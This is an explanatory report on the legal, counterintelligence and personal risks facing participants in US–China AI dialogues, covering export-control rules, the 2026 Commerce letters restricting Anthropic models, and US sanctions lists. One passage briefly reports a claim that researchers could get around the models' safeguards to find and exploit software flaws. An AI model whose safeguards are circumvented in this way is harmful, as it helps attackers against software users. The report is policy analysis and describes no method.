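# Legal, counterintelligence and personal security risks for participants in US–China AI dialogues

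## Who takes part in US–China AI dialogues, and what can happen to them?

US–China AI dialogues are meetings where people from the two countries discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and how to address them. Some are ordinary diplomacy between officials, known as Track 1. In Track 2 dialogues, private experts meet without official standing. Track 1.5 dialogues include both private experts and serving officials, who usually attend in a personal capacity. Think tanks and universities host most of the unofficial meetings, and the guests are academics, retired officials, company staff and policy analysts.

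The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a national security matter and have laws about what their own people may tell the other side and what foreign visitors may collect. An engineer who flies to Beijing for three days of talks about model testing is subject, as a private person, to several of these laws at once.

### What a dialogue looks like

One of the better-documented series concerns the digital economy. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), its eighth round ran from 28 to 31 October 2025 in Beijing. The committee, a New York nonprofit, convened it with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US Director of National Intelligence, led a delegation of eight Americans that included a Stanford scholar, a consultant on Chinese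 technology, a vice president of the insurer Chubb and a trade-association policy chief. The Chinese delegation, about twice as large, included professors from Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang universities, the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association and a vice president of NSIG, a maker of silicon wafers.

The discussion was off the record, which keeps remarks from being published under the speakers' names, but the committee did publish the delegates' names and job titles. It also published several pages of joint recommendations. The delegates wanted the two governments to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers, and to work on compatible ways of testing models. They proposed a high-level dialogue among leading labs and safety experts on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They also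 asked Washington to avoid "unjustified visa denials" for Chinese scholars of semiconductors and AI.

Other dialogue series publish less. R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, has spent seven years in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which he discussed in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs an economics dialogue that includes AI. Its China specialist Scott Kennedy told NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that such talks give each side a "road map" of the other's views and likely reactions. Often the talks produce only this understanding, and nobody outside the room sees it.

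Governments use these meetings. After China cut off military talks in 2022, Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the US National Security Council, and her colleagues floated ideas for resuming them through Track II and then took the results into formal negotiation, she told NPR. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of quiet Track II work for the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both have taken part in this work and may be inclined to overstate its value, and we can't know whether the 2024 understanding would have happened without the dialogues. But Beran is describing what she did as a White House official, which is fairly direct evidence that officials pay attention to what private participants say in these meetings, and intelligence services have the same reason to pay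 attention.

### The talks of 2026

For two years, almost all US–China dialogue on AI was unofficial. The governments held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the US delegation of technical experts and the Chinese delegation of political and foreign-policy officials, and say the conversation drifted to trade.

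President Trump and President Xi agreed to restart AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that China's announcement gave no detail on their scope, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began about four months after the summit. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

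Days later, at a summit in Washington, the presidents agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and promised a meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said what sort of incident would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not announced a date by 17 November. A week later, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month.

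The presidents met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad. Participants therefore have to work while the presidents reach agreements and government departments impose new restrictions.

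The private meetings continued throughout. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins and the think tank New America, told NPR that she had joined several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer and found them "very substantive". She said people speak more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Beijing has signaled some approval. A foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) that China will keep up exchanges through the official dialogue "and other channels". That phrase may reassure organizers somewhat, but it doesn't give their guests any legal protection.

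### Private guests have no immunity

Diplomats are immune from arrest and prosecution under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations because the host state has accepted them as another state's representatives. A professor or company researcher at a Track II meeting has no such immunity, and neither does a retired ambassador on a private visit. A diplomatic passport does not by itself confer it. Immunity is less certain for a serving official at a Track 1.5 meeting, because it generally depends on the host accepting the visit as official, and attending "in a personal capacity" suggests that the visit is not.

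Michael Kovrig was a Canadian diplomat on leave and working for the International Crisis Group, a think tank, when Chinese state security officers detained him in Beijing in December 2018. Canada argued that he still had some immunity. China answered that he was not serving as a diplomat and had entered on an ordinary passport and a business visa. He spent more than a thousand days in custody.

Ordinary criminal, immigration and trade law applies to nearly every dialogue participant. A foreigner in custody can ask to contact their consulate, but consular officers can only visit, pass messages and help find a lawyer, and cannot get the detainee released.

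Five agencies matter most:

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces controls on exports with civilian and military uses.
- The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs American sanctions, including the SDN list of people and organizations with whom Americans may do almost no business.
- The FBI investigates federal crimes and leads counterintelligence inside the United States.
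- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service, and its officers can detain people.
- China's Ministry of Commerce runs the country's own export controls, which cover some technology as well as goods.

### Four kinds of harm

A participant can break a law without knowing it. US export rules cover knowledge as well as hardware, so telling a Chinese colleague in Boston about controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" to China. To impose civil penalties under US export and sanctions law, the government generally does not have to prove that the person knew about the violation. The rules can also change within weeks. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic, an American AI company, released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a government order restricted foreign access to it and to the more capable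 Mythos model. By mid-July, Washington had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved US users. An employee who had planned in May to demonstrate these models to Chinese guests in July would have had to check the law at least twice. Chinese guests face the same risk under Chinese law, which restricts some technology exports and protects a broad range of official information.

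The second harm comes from participants' own governments and institutions. An American academic may have to explain foreign contacts to a university, a grant agency or the FBI, and a former official may lose a security clearance over unreported contacts. An inquiry can hurt a career even if it ends without a charge. Chinese participants answer to an employer, often to the Communist Party, and possibly to the MSS. They often have a voice in policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, one of the delegates in Beijing in 2025, published proposals shortly before the May 2026 summit for technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Her influence makes her worth inviting but also gives her own authorities more reason to care what she says abroad. Some Chinese scholars have said openly that security thinking can go too far. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese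 experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes an essay in which Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned against using AI security as a reason to treat scientific exchange and the movement of talent as threats.

Intelligence services may also take an interest in a participant, as a source, a possible recruit or a suspected spy. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as saying that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going", and that without it the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". She was arguing for talks with officials, but her words also give Chinese counterintelligence officers a reason to watch every American participant, and private participants are easier to reach. Suspicion is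 just as high in Washington. AsiaOne reported that after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent was addressing spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Chinese national. These remain allegations, but they have made personal ties between the two countries' industries a political subject.

Finally, a state can search people, hold them or stop them from leaving. US border officers can inspect a traveler's phone without a warrant and can turn foreign visitors away. Chinese authorities can inspect devices and detain people on national security grounds. They can also impose an exit ban, which stops a person from leaving the country, with or without a criminal charge. This is what most worries American travelers to China. Chinese travelers to the United States more often worry about a refused visa or a long interview at the airport.

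### Exposure by person and place

The table lists the main risks for seven kinds of participant. These risks are possible given the law and the known practices of the two states, but the table does not include estimates of how likely they are.

| Participant | In the United States | In China | In a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| US academic | Deemed exports to Chinese guests; questions from a university or funder about foreign ties | Secrecy and espionage law; device search; exit ban | US export law still applies; approaches by intelligence services |
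| AI company employee | Deemed exports of unpublished technical detail; breach of duties to the employer | As for the academic, with more of value on the laptop and in the head | US export law still applies; theft of data from devices |
| Former official with a clearance | Duty to report foreign contacts; loss of clearance; prosecution for leaks | High interest from the MSS; detention on suspicion of spying | Recruitment attempts; the same reporting and secrecy duties |
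| Chinese academic | Visa refusal; border questioning and device search; approach by the FBI | Need for the employer's approval; scrutiny of what he or she said and to whom | Chinese secrecy law still applies; approaches by foreign services |
| Chinese company researcher | As for the academic, plus US restrictions on the employer and accusations of trade-secret theft | Limits on travel; Chinese controls on technology exports | Both countries' export controls; Chinese secrecy law |
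| Chinese-born US citizen | The same law as for other citizens, with a greater risk of suspicion | Exit ban; pressure through relatives; trouble reaching a US consul if China claims the person as its own citizen | Pressure through relatives in China |
| Third-country organizer | Visa refusal; US sanctions and export law | Full exposure to Chinese law, with only the home country's consulate to call | Home-country law; US controls on passing on American technology |

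Chinese participants face as many kinds of risk as Americans do, and in one respect their position is worse. Flying home from Beijing puts an American out of reach of the Chinese police, but a Chinese researcher who flies home from San Francisco returns to the authorities most likely to ask what he or she said there.

Organizers often choose Singapore or Geneva to avoid these risks. This reduces the risk of arrest considerably, because neither the MSS nor the FBI can arrest anyone there on its own authority. But export and secrecy laws still apply to participants abroad, so an American who gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Geneva has exported it.

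## What may a participant say about AI under US export-control law?

An American at a closed meeting can discuss public research and say almost anything about AI policy without an export license. Sharing unpublished technical details may require one. For example, an engineer may need a license to explain over lunch how her company connects its training chips, even if she hands over no documents.

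The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To apply them to a remark, a participant has to work out whether it contains "technology" or source code, whether the information is public or comes from open research, how BIS classifies it if it is neither, and who will hear it and where. Asking in that order saves work, because most of what people say at dialogues falls outside the EAR at the first questions.

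### Technology and opinion

Under the 2018 act, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, software or another technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes information that does not meet the regulations' definition of technology. A participant may therefore argue that the two governments should warn each other about AI accidents, guess how Congress would receive a treaty, or complain about chip controls, because none of this tells anyone how to build anything. Part 734 also exempts "non-proprietary system descriptions", which should cover a general account of what a model does and how its parts fit together, as long as the speaker leaves out anything confidential.

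Safety work is harder to classify because much of it is engineering. "We test our models for deception before release" is a description, but the code that runs the test, or instructions detailed enough for a listener to rebuild it, could well count as technology or source code. A cautious speaker will assume that they do, then check whether the code or instructions are public.

### Why a closed meeting does not make information public

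The EAR do not control "published" technology or software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information is published once the public can get it and share it without restrictions, for example through a library, an open website or a subscription that anyone may buy. Information in a talk can also count as published, but only if it gets "unlimited distribution" at an event "generally accessible to the interested public".

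An invitation-only dialogue fails this condition, however many people attend. The Chatham House Rule, which some organizers use, doesn't change that. It arguably lets information circulate freely, since participants may repeat what they heard without saying who said it, but the public still couldn't attend and nobody has distributed the information to it. A confidentiality agreement makes the condition even harder to meet. Stony Brook University's *Conferences, Meetings, Seminars ("Events")*, a compliance guide for its staff, treats an event as open only if technically qualified members of the public can attend and take notes. The university's export-control team reviews closed events with international participants.

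The simplest remedy is to publish first. Once a researcher has posted a paper on a public website, she can discuss its contents with anyone, though some encryption software stays controlled after publication. Publishing only works for information that she has the right to release. An employee who posts company secrets to get around export law creates a different legal problem.

Drafts get some protection too. A manuscript counts as published when its author, intending it to become public if accepted, sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, to researchers doing fundamental research, or to the organizers of an open conference. So an American can send a draft to a Chinese co-author. Sending the same draft to participants in a closed dialogue is less safe, because some of them may qualify as researchers but a retired ambassador or a trade-association official probably doesn't.

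Dialogues on shared ways of testing models might qualify for another exemption, for work on technical standards. It covers methods of checking whether a product meets a standard, as long as the participants intend to publish the standard. But apart from some cryptography and satellite technology, it applies only to information under the lightest controls, so it would not cover the details of an advanced chip.

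### Fundamental research

University scientists have more freedom. The EAR define fundamental research as scientific, engineering or mathematical work that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The EAR do not control the results of such research, even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that this holds even if no journal accepts the work.

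This exemption is long-standing. Under an official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), people could send unpublished doctoral research abroad freely if it was fundamental research, and otherwise needed a license or an exception. Company scientists who are free to publish can also use the exemption, and university professors can lose it through the terms of a contract they accept. A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information or delay it briefly to protect a patent, but a general right to block publication takes the work out of the exemption until that right ends.

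The exemption has two limits that matter for AI safety. It covers the results of research, but not controlled material that somebody supplied for the research. If a company gives a university team confidential details of its hardware, the team can't pass them on as its own results. The exemption also ends for any results that the researchers decide to restrict. Safety researchers do this fairly often, for example by publishing the finding that an attack on a model works while withholding the attack itself. The published finding stays outside the EAR, but the withheld attack comes under it, and the researchers then have to classify the attack before they describe it to a foreign colleague.

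### What is on the control list

Information that is subject to the EAR does not always need a license. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of listed item a classification number. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labeled EAR99, and most EAR99 technology can go to China without a license unless BIS restricts the recipient or the intended use.

The entries that matter most for AI concern hardware. Entries 3A090 and 4A090 cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), these items need a license when they go to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargoes. The group includes China, and BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China. Related entries cover the technology for developing and producing this hardware.

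Much of what AI companies guard most closely, such as the recipe for training a language model, seems to have no entry on the Commerce Control List. It would be a trade secret, but sharing it usually wouldn't require an export license. It is harder to predict whether the results of dangerous-capability tests are controlled. A report on whether a model can help build a cyber weapon or a pathogen may include unpublished instructions for building one, and the list has entries for some technology of both kinds. A team that is unsure can ask BIS for a formal classification or an advisory opinion.

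Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behavior, had their own entry on the US export-control list for 22 months, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the entry, numbered 4E091, in January 2025. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train and whose developers keep the weights private, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it.

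A replacement took much longer than expected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent one for White House review on 26 February 2026 and then withdrew it, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported in mid-March. The old text stayed in the regulations, so in August 2026 they still contained a worldwide control on model weights that nobody applied. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 is gone.

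The US control list no longer has an entry specifically for AI models or their weights. Weights that anyone can download count as published, and participants may discuss them freely. Private weights probably fall under EAR99, but BIS can still restrict them by writing to the company that owns them, as it did in June 2026.

### Who hears it, and where

Export law applies to conversation because a speaker can "release" technology to a foreign person by telling them about it, writing it down for them, or letting them look at something that reveals it. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as ways this can happen. Sharing a password also counts if it opens a folder of controlled files.

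For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a green-card holder, or a refugee or other "protected individual". The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Deemed Exports* confirms that these groups are exempt. A Chinese-born professor with a green card can therefore hear anything a US citizen can, but a Chinese citizen on a work visa cannot, even if he works for an American AI company and sits with the American delegation. The EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so BIS treats a Shanghai-born engineer who has since become a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

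If an American tells a Chinese citizen an unpublished detail about an advanced chip, and the detail is on the control list, the legal classification depends on where they are. The disclosure is a deemed export to China if they are in Boston and an export if they are in Beijing. In Singapore it may be both an export and a deemed reexport, because the technology has left the United States and the speaker has then released it to a citizen of a third country. Permission to export the detail to Singapore would not cover releasing it to the Chinese listener. Since November, technology related to these chips has generally needed a license for Singapore too, unless the recipient is a US-headquartered company. Singapore, which organizers chose for its neutrality, has therefore become a slightly more awkward venue for hardware specialists.

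These rules also apply to people who aren't American, because US technology stays under the EAR wherever it goes. A Singaporean institute that lawfully holds US technology can generally pass it to a Chinese visitor only if an American could have exported it to China. Chinese participants face less risk under these rules, since Chinese regulators control what they say about their own country's technology. But a listener who uses or passes on US technology, knowing that someone exported it unlawfully, can also violate the EAR and could face consequences on their next trip to the United States.

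### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

Until the summer of 2026, a company employee could reasonably have thought that letting a Chinese guest type questions into an AI model was not an export, because BIS had said roughly this for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS saw no export when a company ran software on an American server and let foreigners use it remotely, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

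In a letter of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

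This was an is-informed letter, a notice in which BIS tells one company that it needs a license for named exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used such letters, which it doesn't make public, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A ban on access by every foreigner in the world had no precedent.

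The government was worried about hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic answered that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had assessed the risk itself.

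Commerce relied on a section of the 2018 act that lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a provision of the EAR that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers raise several objections. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and the letter did not identify the controlled items that the model was supposedly needed to develop, produce or use. Treating remote use as a release also contradicted advisory opinions that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 and still has on its website. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, and the lawyers take this as a sign that BIS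 doesn't already have it. The military-intelligence provision names particular countries, yet Commerce used it against all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

Mayer Brown advises technology companies and may be inclined to read the government's powers narrowly, but it concedes that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The argument from the pending bill is not decisive, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency arguably already has. But the conflict with BIS's own published opinions is hard to explain away, as is the use of a provision about a few countries to cover the whole world.

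Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took these questions to court in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers that depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction to block its enforcement. The court appears not to have ruled on the legal questions, and the government dropped the restrictions a week later, so Legion no longer needed most of what it had asked for.

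The retreat came in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, so, read literally, it let Anthropic's foreign engineers work with Mythos 5 but not with Fable 5, the less capable model.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the export controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

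Accounts differ on how complete this was. S&P Global (2026) called it a partial reversal, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that Mythos 5 was still restricted in mid-July. Anthropic promised worldwide access the next day only for Fable 5. Perhaps the legal control ended while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted under its understanding with the government. In that case, an employee who wants to show a model to foreigners has to check what the company has promised the government as well as what the law requires.

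### Showing a model to a foreign participant

No general rule now prohibits American companies from demonstrating AI models to Chinese visitors. BIS has not withdrawn its old opinions on remote access, and reading a model's answers on a screen does not give a visitor its weights or code. An ordinary demonstration of a model that anyone can use is probably lawful.

An unreleased model is riskier to discuss because the company may have received a letter that few people know about. BIS doesn't publish these letters, so an organizer can't look them up, and the company's own researchers may not know about them. BIS can also send them quickly. Kessler told Congress that the agency doesn't need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments first, and that companies now know it has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Members of both parties questioned this approach,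 and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Their criticism doesn't prevent BIS from sending more.

If an American types the prompts while foreign guests watch, the guests can get less out of the model, but it is unsettled whether this counts as giving them access. The model's answers can also be a problem, whether or not the model itself is controlled. If an answer contains unpublished design information for a controlled chip, the people who read it may have received controlled technology.

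Policy is moving toward more control over remote use. BIS described its November 2026 rule on data centers as bringing controls on remote access to chips into line with those on physical shipment. The rule covers computing power, not conversations with a chatbot, but a company would still be unwise to rely on a 2009 advisory opinion when planning next year's demonstrations.

### Military intelligence and military technology

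Americans need a license to give some kinds of help even if the information is public. Part 734 extends the EAR to certain activities of "US persons", wherever they are, that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to missiles, and to military intelligence in China and some other countries. The prohibition covers services as well as goods and technology if the person knows what the work may assist. An American who teaches officers of a Chinese military intelligence unit to use a freely available model could violate the prohibition without disclosing any secrets.

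The question is whether a participant is knowingly working for such a unit, and an ordinary exchange of views with a retired Chinese general is far from that. Follow-up requests deserve more care than the meeting itself, for instance when an institute whose clients the participant can't identify offers to pay for a tutorial or a written assessment.

Weapons technology comes under a separate set of rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These cover "technical data" about items on the US Munitions List, and the University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* points out that telling or showing such data to a foreign person anywhere counts as an export. The ITAR are stricter about nationality because they consider every country in which a person has ever held citizenship, so the Shanghai-born engineer with a Canadian passport is still Chinese under these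 rules. The State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for China.

The ITAR also restrict "defense services", meaning help to foreigners with designing, building, repairing or using military equipment. Stony Brook warns its staff that such help may need permission even when it draws only on public information. This could affect dialogues on military AI. Participants can argue about whether a human should approve every strike and discuss published US policy on autonomous weapons. An American engineer who explains to Chinese counterparts how to make a targeting system fail safely runs a greater legal risk, even if the purpose is to prevent an accidental war, because the ITAR contain no general exemption for good intentions.

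### Penalties

A person who willfully violates the EAR or the ITAR can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Even for an unwitting violation of the EAR, BIS can impose a civil fine of roughly $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also take away export privileges, which might harm a company's researcher more than the fine.

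Academics have gone to prison for breaking export-control law. John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to improve the flight of drones. He let graduate students from China and Iran see technical data from the project, and took some of it on a lecture trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year sentence. He had a military contract and his university had warned him, so his case is very different from a careless answer at a seminar.

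There is no well-known prosecution over remarks at an unofficial dialogue on AI. This is somewhat reassuring, but conversations leave little evidence, and such meetings have only recently begun to include many people from AI companies. BIS has also requested an increase in its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global. Someone who realizes after a session that they said too much should speak to an export lawyer promptly, because BIS generally treats people more leniently when they report their own violations.

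### Four items at a closed meeting

A hypothetical invitation-only workshop in Boston brings together a dozen Americans and a dozen Chinese citizens without green cards. No restricted organization or military intelligence unit is involved. The agenda has four technical items.

An American researcher can present all of a safety evaluation that her institute has published on its website, and answer questions about anything in it. But a Chinese colleague might ask how the team got the model to reveal a dangerous ability, a method the report left out on purpose. Neither exemption covers the answer, because it is unpublished and the team has chosen to restrict it. She may still be free to give it if it turns out to be EAR99, but she can't work that out on the spot. The sensible reply is that she will stay with what is in the report. Stony Brook gives its staff similar advice, including for conversations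 on the sidelines.

Suppose a professor presents university research that he has not yet written up. If he intends to publish everything and has signed nothing that would let a sponsor stop him, the work is fundamental research, and he can discuss it even in a closed meeting. If a company shared an unreleased model or confidential hardware details with his group, he should separate his own findings from what the company supplied before he speaks. Posting a draft before the workshop would be safer still, because then nobody has to argue about whether he intended to publish.

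The third speaker works for an AI company and has brought slides on how it connects tens of thousands of advanced chips into one cluster. The slides are confidential, so neither exemption applies. Some of the content, such as the floor plan or the electricity bill, may be harmless. But the design of the servers and of the links between chips may well be technology for hardware under entries 3A090 and 4A090, which needs a license for China. The company should have had the slides classified for export control weeks earlier. If it hasn't, he should drop the talk or give a different one from public sources, even if the workshop moves to Singapore.

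Finally, a colleague from the same company wants to demonstrate an unreleased model. The control list has no entry for the model, and BIS's older opinions suggest that using it on a remote server is not an export. Before the demonstration, she needs written confirmation from the company's export lawyers that no is-informed letter covers the model and that the company has made no promise to the government about who may see it. She should get this confirmation in the same week as the workshop, because a letter can arrive within days of a model's release. Even with that confirmation, she would do better to prepare her questions in advance than to let the guests choose them, and to keep the system's code and internal documents off the screen. If she only wants to show how the company tests for dangerous behavior, a public model will usually work just as well.

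## May organizers invite people from blacklisted institutions?

Organizers may usually invite people from blacklisted institutions. The US government has blacklisted many Chinese institutions that work on AI, but most of them are on lists that restrict exports, investment or Pentagon contracts, and none of those lists forbids a conversation. The exception is the Treasury's SDN list, which bars Americans from almost all dealings with those on it, including services. An organizer who confuses the lists may break the law or turn away people who could lawfully have come. China also has its own lists, and it can penalize organizations for carrying out American sanctions.

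### What each US list forbids

Exporters need a license from BIS to send controlled goods, software or technical information to any organization on the Entity List. The list includes Huawei and the facial-recognition company SenseTime. In March 2025 BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit lab that had hosted Western scientists for talks on AI safety a year earlier. An American can still invite a researcher from any of these organizations, buy her dinner and pay for her flight. WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* notes that the US limits business with such organizations but has no rules about publishing their research or meeting them at conferences.

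The Entity List matters once the discussion becomes technical. For many listed organizations, BIS requires a license even for technology that is not on the Commerce Control List. An engineer who could lawfully tell an unlisted Chinese university how her company trains its models may therefore need a license to tell a listed lab. The EAR does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, whoever receives them. The list names organizations, not their individual employees, but a researcher who attends on her lab's behalf will bring what she learns back to the lab, so a careful speaker treats telling her as telling the lab.

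In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended these restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organizations. It suspended the rule about six weeks later, during a truce in the trade war with China. The suspension would have ended on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. For now, a subsidiary that BIS has not named is outside the Entity List, though a listed parent is a reason to ask more questions. The rule will return unless BIS extends the suspension again, so anyone planning a meeting for late January will need to check after the 10th. It would mostly affect corporate subsidiaries and joint ventures, since a typical Chinese university has no shareholders.

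The SDN list is much stricter. Americans may not give funds, goods or services to the people and organizations on it, or accept any from them. The same applies to companies at least half owned by SDNs. Plane tickets, hotel rooms and lecture fees all count. Baptista of Reuters notes that the Treasury often uses the list against militants and drug traffickers. The Chinese names on it include alleged state hackers and several oil refineries that the US government accuses of dealing in Iranian oil. Huawei and SenseTime are not on it, although journalists sometimes write as if they were.

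The Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" restricts dialogues the least, although its name sounds the most alarming. It is often called the 1260H list, after the section of the 2021 defense act that created it. An update on 8 June 2026 added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's leading AI developers, and brought the total to 188 companies, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. Since 30 June, the Defense Department generally cannot sign or renew contracts with these companies or others they control, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026) explains. A ban on indirect purchases from them takes effect a year later.

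Those rules bind the Pentagon and concern its suppliers, so they don't stop a think tank from inviting an Alibaba researcher. But Holland & Knight (2026) warns that a listed company is more likely to end up under a ban on American investment, and that exporters have to consider whether it counts as a military user of their products. Several of the newly listed companies have talked of suing. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has so far defended the list successfully in court, so Alibaba probably won't come off it soon.

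The table shows how the three lists apply to four ordinary steps in organizing a dialogue. It excludes technology that already needs a license for China.

| | Entity List | SDN list | Pentagon list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting | Yes | Probably, for an exchange of views in which the guest receives nothing of value | Yes |
| Hosting | Yes, but lending equipment or sharing unpublished technology may need a license | Meals and lodging need a license | Yes |
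| Paying for travel | Yes | Needs a license | Yes, subject to the terms of any Pentagon grant |
| Co-writing | Yes, from published material and fundamental research; other technical input may need a license | Risky without OFAC's permission | Yes |

An organizer in Singapore or Geneva is not a US person under sanctions law, but its American participants and the banks that handle its dollar payments are. OFAC can also penalize a non-US person who causes a US person to violate sanctions. A Swiss institute with one American co-chair should therefore follow the SDN column too.

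### Where the exemption for information ends

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, does not let the president regulate personal communication that transfers nothing of value. In 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment, which protects the import and export of "informational materials", and in 1994 extended it to newer media. An American can therefore generally email an SDN about arms control or send him a published report.

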